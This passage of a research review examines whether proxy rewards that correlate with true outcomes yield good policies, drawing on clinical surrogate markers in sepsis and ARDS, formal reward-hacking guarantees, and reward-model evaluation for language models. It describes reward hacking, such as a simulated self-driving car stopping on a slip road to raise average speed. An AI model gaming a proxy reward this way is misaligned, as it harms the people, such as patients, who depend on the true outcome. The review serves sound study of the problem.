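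In *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Wiedemann and Arroliga explain why survival showed the opposite pattern. Only about 16% of ARDS deaths result from respiratory failure itself. Most result from the failure of other organs, which overstretched lungs can cause by releasing inflammatory substances into the blood. Patients given smaller breaths averaged 15 days without organ failure, compared with 12 for the others.

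A reward based on organ function would have favoured the right treatment only if it covered enough time. The two groups had the same average creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, for the first four days and differed only later. Many of the sepsis records in earlier examples end 48 hours after diagnosis, too early to show an effect like this.

Later trials of other ARDS treatments suggest that oxygenation is an unreliable marker in general. One trial of 549 patients tested higher pressure between breaths, which keeps the air sacs open. Critical Care Reviews reports that on the first day, the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen supplied was 220 with the higher pressure and 168 with the lower, but mortality did not improve. *Personalized Respiratory Support in ARDS* reviews trials of inhaled nitric oxide and of turning patients onto their fronts.

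| Treatment | Oxygenation | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller breaths | Worse at first | Lower |
| Higher pressure between breaths | Better | No clear difference |
| Inhaled nitric oxide | Better | No clear difference, and more kidney problems |
| Lying face down | Better | Lower |

Oxygenation correctly predicted the benefit of lying face down. Anyone who tested only that treatment might have concluded that oxygenation was a good surrogate.

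### Lactate as a target

Blood pressure and oxygenation were by-products or intermediate goals in those trials. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial tested the pursuit of a marker more directly, because both groups could receive the same treatments but differed in which marker doctors tried to normalise. *Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation* describes how the trial randomised 424 patients with septic shock in five Latin American countries to one of two targets for eight hours. Doctors aimed for a lactate below 2 mmol/L or a fall of at least 20% every two hours in one group, and for a normal capillary refill time in the other. Capillary refill time is the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after someone presses it.

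Refill time and lactate both predict death. *Can Peripheral Skin Perfusion Be Used to Assess Organ Perfusion* cites a sepsis study in which patients whose refill time was still abnormal after initial fluids had almost six times the mortality of the others. Patients with both poor skin circulation and high lactate do worse still. Checking against patient outcomes would therefore support a reward based on either marker.

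In the trial, 43.4% of patients died within 28 days with the lactate target and 34.9% with the refill target. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is suggestive at best. *Early goal-directed therapy using a physiological holistic view*, the trial's published plan, had given a reason to expect fewer deaths with the refill target. Lactate can stay high for reasons other than poor blood flow, so a doctor who keeps treating until it falls may give too much fluid. Refill time responds faster and so gives an earlier signal to stop.

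*A lactate-targeted resuscitation strategy may be associated with higher mortality* reports deaths among patients whose refill time was normal two hours into the trial. Mortality was 40% in those assigned to the lactate target and 23% in those assigned to the refill target. This fits the idea that doctors kept treating patients whose circulation had already recovered. However, refill time was measured after treatment began, so selecting patients by it may have left the two groups unequally ill.

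The 2025 successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, compared a strategy based on refill time with usual care rather than with a lactate target, so it does not settle the question. Patients in the refill group needed organ support for less time, but 28-day mortality was almost the same in both groups.

These trials matter for sepsis rewards because nearly every system described so far can choose the action that may have caused harm, which was giving more fluid to lower lactate. Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both rewarded falls in lactate.

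### Changes in SOFA score

The evidence is more encouraging for changes in SOFA. De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, collected 87 trials that reported both SOFA and mortality. They calculated the treatment's effect on SOFA and on the odds of death in each trial, then measured how well the first predicted the second across the trials.

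The answer depended on how the trials used the score. The table compares the trial-level results with the AUCs that de Grooth and colleagues cite from observational studies.

| Measure | AUC for death across patients | Number of trials | Mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed day | 0.73 to 0.85 | 58 | 3% |
| Score on a fixed day minus starting score | 0.62 to 0.76 | 18 | 35% |
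| Highest score during the stay | 0.90 to 0.92 | 9 | 36% |

A researcher choosing between the first two measures by checking them against outcomes would have picked the score on a fixed day, because it predicts death better across patients. In trials, however, that score barely tracked treatment effects. The change in score tracked them much better, although it predicted death less well across patients. The highest score did well on both, but with only nine trials, its trial-level relationship was not statistically significant.

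This favours process rewards that give points for each fall in SOFA, since their undiscounted return is the overall change in score. It gives less support to rewards for a low score at each step. MedR's ground-truth score differs from both because it counts the hours a patient spends close to the starting SOFA.

The advantage of change scores may come partly from which trials happened to report them, since the three rows come from largely different trials. Most of the trials were small, with a median of 64 patients, so one group can easily start out sicker by chance. Subtracting the starting score would correct for this, but when de Grooth and colleagues adjusted the fixed-day results for starting scores, the results did not improve. *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old*, from 2023, points out that 35% is far below the 85% it gives as the standard for surrogates in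 cancer trials.

De Grooth and colleagues also overstate how much mortality changes with SOFA. Their slope for all 25 trials of change scores, 0.70, is the change in the log-odds of death for a difference of one standard deviation. They use it as the effect of one SOFA point, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.70, or about 2. They report a standard deviation of 2.64 points, so one point corresponds to an odds ratio of e^(0.70/2.64), or about 1.3. In a trial with 28% mortality, lowering SOFA by one extra point would then correspond to a mortality of about 23%, instead of the 16% that an odds ratio of 2 implies.

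Deaths can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial if researchers average only the survivors' scores. Suppose that on day seven, 80 of 100 patients would have a SOFA score of 5 and the other 20 would have a score of 15, for an average of 7. If a treatment kills the 20 sickest patients before then, the survivors' average improves to 5. De Grooth and colleagues recommend either carrying forward the last score of patients who die or giving them the maximum of 24. In this example, using 24 raises the average to 8.8. But it also makes mortality part of the marker, so some of the marker's correlation with mortality is automatic. Designers of process rewards have to make the same choice about how to treat a trajectory's last step.

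### From one treatment to a policy that searches

Researchers choose a treatment to test because they have some reason to think it will help, and then measure the marker. A learning system instead searches for whatever improves the marker. In the invented trials, testing treatment A alone would have been reassuring, because both the marker and mortality improved. But suppose another treatment gives 90% of patients a normal marker and raises mortality to 40%. A policy rewarded for the marker would choose that treatment over all the others. The more options a policy has, the more likely it is that one of them improves the marker in a way that harms patients.

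Most sepsis systems choose from a small set of actions, such as 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so they can't discover a drug like 546C88. But they can combine those doses in sequences that no trial has tested, and they repeat a choice every few hours for as long as the reward keeps rising. In a trial, doctors can stop treatment when a patient looks worse, and a monitoring board can stop the whole trial, as happened with 546C88.

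A policy also changes the care that follows each reading, which is the same problem that weakened the surrogate in bowel cancer. If low lactate is correlated with survival partly because doctors watch patients with high lactate more closely and treat them differently, the correlation may change once a policy makes those decisions.

Combining several markers in one reward should help when a harmful treatment improves some of them and worsens others. For 546C88, a reward that included the heart's output could have counted against the drug. The weights matter, though. If a reward gives one point for reaching the target pressure and one for stopping other vasopressors, and subtracts one for a fall in the heart's output, a drug that does all three still earns a point. Adding markers also helps less when they all miss the same harm. Oxygenation and carbon dioxide were both better with the larger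 breaths in ARDS, so a reward that combined them would have been no safer than one that used either alone.

Past trials could test a reward better than the usual check of correlating returns with outcomes. Researchers could calculate the return of every patient in a finished trial and see whether the group with lower mortality had the higher average return. Randomisation would keep severity from biasing the comparison. A ventilation reward should favour the group given smaller breaths in the ARDS Network's trial, and a sepsis reward should favour placebo over 546C88. Each trial compares only two treatments, so the test would need a range of trials, including some where the treatment improved a familiar marker but more patients died.

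## Simulated tasks: when correlation guarantees a better policy

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward at every step and can run any policy without harming anyone. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses five simulated tasks to show that a proxy can correlate with the true reward and still produce a much worse policy when a learning system maximises it. The paper also proves that the correlation guarantees an improvement under a certain condition.

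### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that a policy scores well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. It is hard to define precisely, because a policy trained on an irrelevant reward would also do badly, and few people would call that hacking. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) therefore counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy. The base policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

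The correlation is over single steps. Let μ_base(s, a) be the share of time the base policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less if there is discounting. For a proxy P and a true reward R, the correlation is

r = average of [(P − mean of P) / σ_P] × [(R − mean of R) / σ_R]

where the averages and the standard deviations σ all come from μ_base. The proxy qualifies if r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy that falls short of the best possible one but beats the base policy is not hacking.

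### Five tasks with a known true reward

The glucose task simulates people with type 1 diabetes, and the policy decides how much insulin to give them. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional automatic insulin controller.

In the traffic task, the policy steers a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In the tomato task, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The last task trains a chatbot using a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger model as the true reward.

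In all five tasks, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows median true returns over five training runs.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
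| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |

Every policy trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy it was meant to improve. In the traffic simulation, a self-driving car stopped permanently on the slip road. The cars behind it never reached the motorway, and the cars already there drove faster, which raised the average speed. Human drivers rarely stop like this, so data from the base policy could not have shown that average speed can rise without commutes getting shorter.

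### Deriving the guarantee

The proof uses standardized rewards, z_P and z_R, which are the number of standard deviations each reward is from its average under the base policy. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average of their product is r.

1. Define e = z_P − r·z_R, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
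2. Under a new policy, the average of e is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, with both gains in standard deviations.
3. Since e averages 0 under the base policy, its average under the new one equals Σ(μ_new − μ_base)·e, summed over all states and actions.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of a sum of products, shows that this sum is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² = Σ(μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base.

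Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

χ² is the chi-squared distance between the two policies' distributions of states and actions. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and infinite if the new policy does anything the base policy never does, in which case there is no guarantee. If researchers reweight N independent steps from the base policy to represent the new one, the effective sample size is about N/(1 + χ²), so a distance of 1 halves it.

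For r = 0.6, √(1 − r²) is 0.8. At a distance of 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. At a distance of 0.1, it must rise by more than about 0.25.

These requirements are demanding because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², which is 1 at the first distance and 0.32 at the second. The new policy therefore has to achieve more than 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. At a distance of 1, even the largest gain guarantees a true gain of only 0.33 standard deviations. The required share falls to 44% with r = 0.9 and rises to 95% with r = 0.3.

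### The guarantee in the invented hospital

The hospital with 800 mild and 200 severe cases shows how the definition and the guarantee deal with severity. The true reward is a patient's chance of survival, given the severity and the treatment.

| Reward | Correlation r | Change in mortality if a policy maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for treating | 0.64 | +3.8 points |
| +1 for treating | −0.64 | −2.2 points |
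| Minus initial severity | 0.98 | anything from −2.2 to +3.8 points |

The reward that penalises treatment qualifies as a correlated proxy, and maximising it is reward hacking, but the reward that leads to the best policy does not qualify. Severity can therefore distort a correlation over states and actions, just as it distorts an outcome check.

The guarantee avoids this mistake. Treating nobody raises the first proxy by 0.59 standard deviations at a χ² distance of 1.9, where the guarantee requires more than 1.06. Smaller changes in treatment would not qualify either, because the proxy gain in this hospital never exceeds 68% of √χ² and the guarantee requires 77%. The severity reward has a nearly perfect correlation, but its proxy gain is always zero, so the guarantee never applies to it.

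Like any adjustment for severity, this protection depends on complete records.

### Why a correlation with deaths is different

An outcome check compares a patient's whole return with death, while r compares the proxy reward with the true reward at single steps. The two correlations can differ greatly. Suppose every stay has 10 steps, half of the patients survive, and the true reward at the last step is +100 for survival or −100 for death. A proxy gives +1 at every step to patients who will survive and −1 to those who will die. The proxy's return has a correlation of 1 with survival, but its correlation with the true reward over steps is only 0.32, because the true reward is zero at nine of the ten steps.

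Luck also weakens a correlation with actual deaths. In the invented hospital, the penalty for treating correlates at 0.64 with patients' chances of survival but only at 0.29 with whether they survived.

The proof works for whole trajectories if r is the correlation between return and survival. The distance must then compare how likely each complete trajectory is under the two policies, and it is usually very large. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, about 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight under the learned policy, which implies an estimated distance of at least 153. With r = 0.6, the average return would have to rise by about 10 standard deviations to guarantee fewer deaths. Even a strong published correlation between return and mortality therefore guarantees almost nothing about a policy that departs from clinicians' decisions throughout a stay.

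### Penalising distance from the base policy

One way to train a policy using this guarantee is to maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which estimates the χ² distance with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' steps.

With the best λ, this penalty produced better policies than the base policy in all five tasks. In the glucose task, the true return rose to −47,600, close to the −43,400 that a policy trained on the true reward achieved.

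A more common penalty, used in training chatbots, compares only the actions the two policies take in each state. In the glucose task, its best result was −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy. Small differences in action can add up over a long task. If one policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a safe state and another has a 2% chance, the chance of still being safe after 50 steps is 61% for the first and 36% for the second. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general. A sepsis policy that stays close to clinicians' doses in every state could still bring patients into conditions that clinicians rarely see.

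The good results for ORPO depended on choosing λ by the true return, which nobody would know in practice. In the glucose task, only three of the seven settings tried for the penalty on states and actions beat the base policy. At the strongest setting, the penalty is at least as large as any possible proxy gain, so a harmful change should never improve the penalised objective, yet the true return was −113,300. The guarantee assumes an exact distance and complete optimisation, and the algorithm only approximates both.

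### Correcting the reward with preferences

Staying close to the base policy helps little if that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tries to correct the proxy instead. The method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy. A person then compares two trajectories, one from each policy, and picks the better one. The method uses these choices to learn a correction to add to the proxy, then repeats the process.

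Many corrections would fit the same answers. If the proxy ranks the wrong trajectory higher, the correction could raise the reward of the better one or lower the reward of the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse one, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. It also tends to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Both tendencies fade over successive rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

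Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on all the tasks except the chatbot, using preferences simulated from the true reward. The method beat the reference policy in every task. By the end of training, it also matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and the distance penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. In the glucose task, however, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse, so the correction had not fully fixed the reward.

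They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of trajectories without error and judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. The experiments did not meet these conditions because they used noisy preferences based on total reward.

This method, unlike an outcome check, collects evidence about the situations the new policy creates, where a proxy is most likely to fail. In intensive care, collecting that evidence would mean treating patients with an untested policy or relying on a simulator.

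### Training against the worst possible reward

In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took a more pessimistic approach. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Their method finds the one under which the current policy does worst, trains the policy to do better on it, and repeats. In the same units as before, their guarantee is

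true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For r = 0.6 and a distance of 1, the new formula guarantees a true gain of 0.19 at a proxy gain of 0.9, compared with 0.17 under the earlier formula. At a proxy gain of 1, it guarantees 0.6 instead of 0.33. Both formulas turn positive at the same proxy gain, 0.8 in this case, so the new one gives a larger guaranteed gain but does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

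The table gives average true returns from their experiments, with a newly trained reference policy for each task.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, though ORPO did better in three of them. The main advantage of worst-case training was a better worst-case score. In the glucose task, that score was −1.7, compared with −27.5 for ORPO, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. But worst-case training still had a worst-case score below zero in every task. For each of its policies, some reward with the assumed correlation would make the policy worse than the reference, so the correlation did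 not guarantee any of the improvements.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many of the worst possibilities. Its worst-case scores were 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu, Sun and Zheng repeated the test with features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Designers of medical rewards face the same difficulty, because their list of features will omit any harm they did not think to measure.

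The method also needs a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case score. For glucose, they chose r = 0.9. This way of choosing r is questionable because assuming a higher correlation usually makes the worst case look better. In the glucose task, every value from 0.1 to 0.6 produced a policy worse than the reference, even though in theory assuming a low correlation should make training more cautious. Policies trained with ORPO's strongest penalty also did not behave as the theory predicts.

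They suggest estimating r from a sample of steps where the true reward is known. With 100 independent steps and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Using the lower end raises the required share of the largest possible proxy gain from 80% to 89%. Steps from the same patient are not independent, so a hospital would need more than 100 steps to reach this precision.

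### Distances that ignore harmless differences

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is the method that Gleave and colleagues proposed for comparing two rewards regardless of any potential differences added to them. For a step from state s to state s′ with action a, it replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from fixed distributions. If R contains a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), that term cancels out. The EPIC distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their adjusted versions over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by a potential, a constant or a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

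A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose if it is optimal for the proxy. This holds only if the chosen transitions give enough weight to everything that the best policies for the two rewards would do. Transitions from patient records may not do this if one of those policies uses doses that clinicians avoid. EPIC also averages over random transitions, including some that could never happen, such as a patient going from cardiac arrest to full health in four hours.

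In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) use the environment's actual transition probabilities instead. Their distances also ignore reward differences that average out over the possible next states. They prove that the worst-case loss is small when two rewards are close together and can be large when they are far apart. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

Both methods need the true reward written out in full, and STARC needs the transition probabilities as well. They suit simulators, where researchers have both the reward and the probabilities. In a hospital, the methods could show whether two candidate rewards are effectively the same, but not whether either is right.

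### Low error on the training data

Developers usually test a reward function learned from data by checking how accurately it predicts the true reward on data similar to its training data. Laidlaw and colleagues show that low error implies a high correlation. If the average squared error is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked whether low error in a learned reward leads to a good policy. They measured regret, the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the trained policy. If the data include every state and action, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But the rarer some actions are in the data, the lower the error has to be. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a policy can be optimal for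 the learned reward and still have high regret.

For example, suppose clinicians give a very high dose at one step in 1,000. A learned reward is 3 standard deviations too high for that dose and exactly right at all other steps. The average squared error is only 0.9% of the variance, so r is at least 0.991. If the dose's true reward is 1 standard deviation below average, a policy that always gives it appears to be 2 standard deviations better than the clinicians but is actually 1 standard deviation worse.

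This policy does not meet the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The distance is 999, so even with r = 0.991, the proxy would have to rise by about 4.2 standard deviations to meet it. The developer would not find the problem with the usual check, because the average error would stay just as low on any number of new patients treated the same way.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can occur when training penalises departures from a reference policy. This is compatible with the guarantee, which compares a policy only with the base policy, so a policy can meet it and still fall far short of the best available treatment.

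## Language models and robots: comparing the check with trained policies

With chatbots and robots, researchers can train a policy on a candidate reward and measure how good it is. If they do this for many rewards, they can see whether the rewards that score best on a check also produce the best policies.

### How researchers test a reward model

The reward for a chatbot usually comes from a reward model, which is a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and return a score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer people preferred. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

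exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The whole answer counts as one trajectory, and its score is the return.

The standard check is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. In mathematics and coding, a program can often verify answers, so a correct answer replaces the preferred one.

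*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of this test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six subject areas, the reward model picks the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues then used reward models in two ways. One was best-of-16 selection, in which a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

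They also used 17 reward models to train a language model called Tulu with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Tulu's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
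| Three built on Tulu and deliberately trained badly | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on another model, Llama | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but training on them barely improved Tulu. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark score and the result after PPO. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but choosing the highest scorer would have been a mistake here. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the language model one plans to train.

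Selection is easier to predict partly because it can't change the policy much. Choosing the best of 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely. Training has no such limit, so answers the original model almost never wrote can become common. For the same reason, the guarantee from correlation weakens as the policy moves further from the base policy.

### Tests with human votes and simulated preferences

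Malik and colleagues measured results on standard tasks, while Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people's judgments. They trained nine copies of the same Llama model, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy was trained to prefer the top-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes.

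Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on individual pairs of answers was the best predictor of the votes, and the full set of tests reached a correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures on the same nine models, which tends to inflate the highest correlation.

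The weakest predictor was how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched people's ranking. This agreement had almost no correlation with the results of training. A reward model can apparently learn which chatbots write better answers on average without being good at comparing two answers to the same question.

Human votes are expensive, so most studies use another reward model in place of human preferences. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 for selection and 0.61 for PPO.

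Their theoretical model shows how much accuracy matters if errors are random. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For each point by which selection raises the proxy score, the true reward rises on average by

sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

points. Wen and colleagues solve their equations numerically, but they reduce to this formula. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 60% only about a tenth is.

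In this model, the true reward never falls, however hard one selects for the proxy. In the experiments, it fell in some cases but kept rising in others with similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, not whether a policy can exploit its errors. For example, a reward model that is wrong about a random quarter of pairs is much safer than one that is wrong about a quarter because it always prefers confident answers.

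The study also found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs compared very good answers with average ones, and predicted selection results better when they compared average answers with poor ones. This makes sense because PPO changed the policy more, so its answers were more often near the top of the range.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt, and raises it more the further above they are. If a reward model scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49, it ranks them correctly, but training on those scores changes the policy very little.

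In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward model's scores for the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Dividing v by eight therefore doubles the minimum time.

To test this, they trained a small language model on six reward models, with all scores adjusted to a common scale. Five were ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. They made the sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. The sixth model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of rounds, even the true reward improved the policy more slowly than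 one of the reward models did.

After one round, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Accuracy and variance together predicted the early gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is due in large part to the deliberately squeezed reward, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, policies trained on the proxies stopped improving earlier, and some could get worse.

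The variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives different scores to two answers that one language model often writes and another never writes, only the first language model can learn from the difference. So no single ranking of reward models is right for every language model.

### Results from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They got somewhat better predictions by ignoring mistakes about answers that scored below the policy's average, because training makes such answers less common anyway.

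They also explain how a mistake in the reward model can help. In a simple version of training, the push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 towards the excellent answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 towards the mediocre one. The policy learns the mediocre answer first and can keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the excellent one without this delay.

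This matters for rewards that give partial credit. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success taught it both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

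The models' explanations differed more than their choices. On one benchmark, when RRM-32B chose the right answer, its reasoning did not match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A reward model can make the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement learns to write bullet points.

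Across seven reward models, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained models' average performance, depending on the benchmark. Counting a choice as correct only if the explanation also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This difference depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published averages give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking explanations still looks useful, but mainly because it exposed one bad reward model that accuracy did not.

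| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Selection | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Training | 0.72, or −0.72 without three bad models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Training | 0.77 for the full set of tests |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Selection | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Training | 0.61 |
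| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Training | −0.40 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, for each of four language models | Training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Training | 0.22 to 0.38 |

### When the reward recognises easy problems

Most of these benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt. If researchers instead pool answers to many problems and check whether higher-scoring answers are more often correct, problem difficulty confounds the result, as severity of illness does in hospital data.

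Suppose a set of maths problems is half easy and half hard. A language model solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. One reward model gives every solution to an easy problem 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.1, whether or not it is right. A second reward model's scores don't depend on difficulty, but it scores a right solution higher than a wrong one 70% of the time.

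| Measure | Recognises easy problems | Recognises right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across all solutions | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AUC within a problem | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Problems solved when it picks the better of two solutions | 50% | 53.6% |

The reward model that scores problems by how easy they are would easily pass an outcome check, and its scores equal the true chances of success. But it gives the same score to any two solutions to the same problem, so using it to select solutions leaves the share of problems solved at 50%. Training on it wouldn't help either because, like the severity reward in the invented hospital, it gives every policy the same return.

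Pooled results can be misleading in real data too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used estimates of each AI system's capability and each task's difficulty to predict which attempts would succeed. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.806, although this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Assuming that all tasks were equally hard still gave 0.715, because some systems were better than others.

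Scores from reward models built on language models could easily reflect a problem's difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) measured difficulty by how much text a model wrote to solve a problem. Predictions from four language models' internal representations had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with this measure. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used a reward model's scores for solution steps to find questions that a language model would struggle with, without access to the correct answers. This method found 92% of the difficult questions, and 70% of the questions it flagged were difficult. Some of this success must come from recognising wrong solutions, so the result doesn't show how much the scores reflect difficulty alone.

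*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of solutions. They recognised correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they recognised wrong ones. A reward based on these judgements would reject correct solutions more often on hard problems, where successes are rare and a policy most needs to learn from them.

### Measurements within problems

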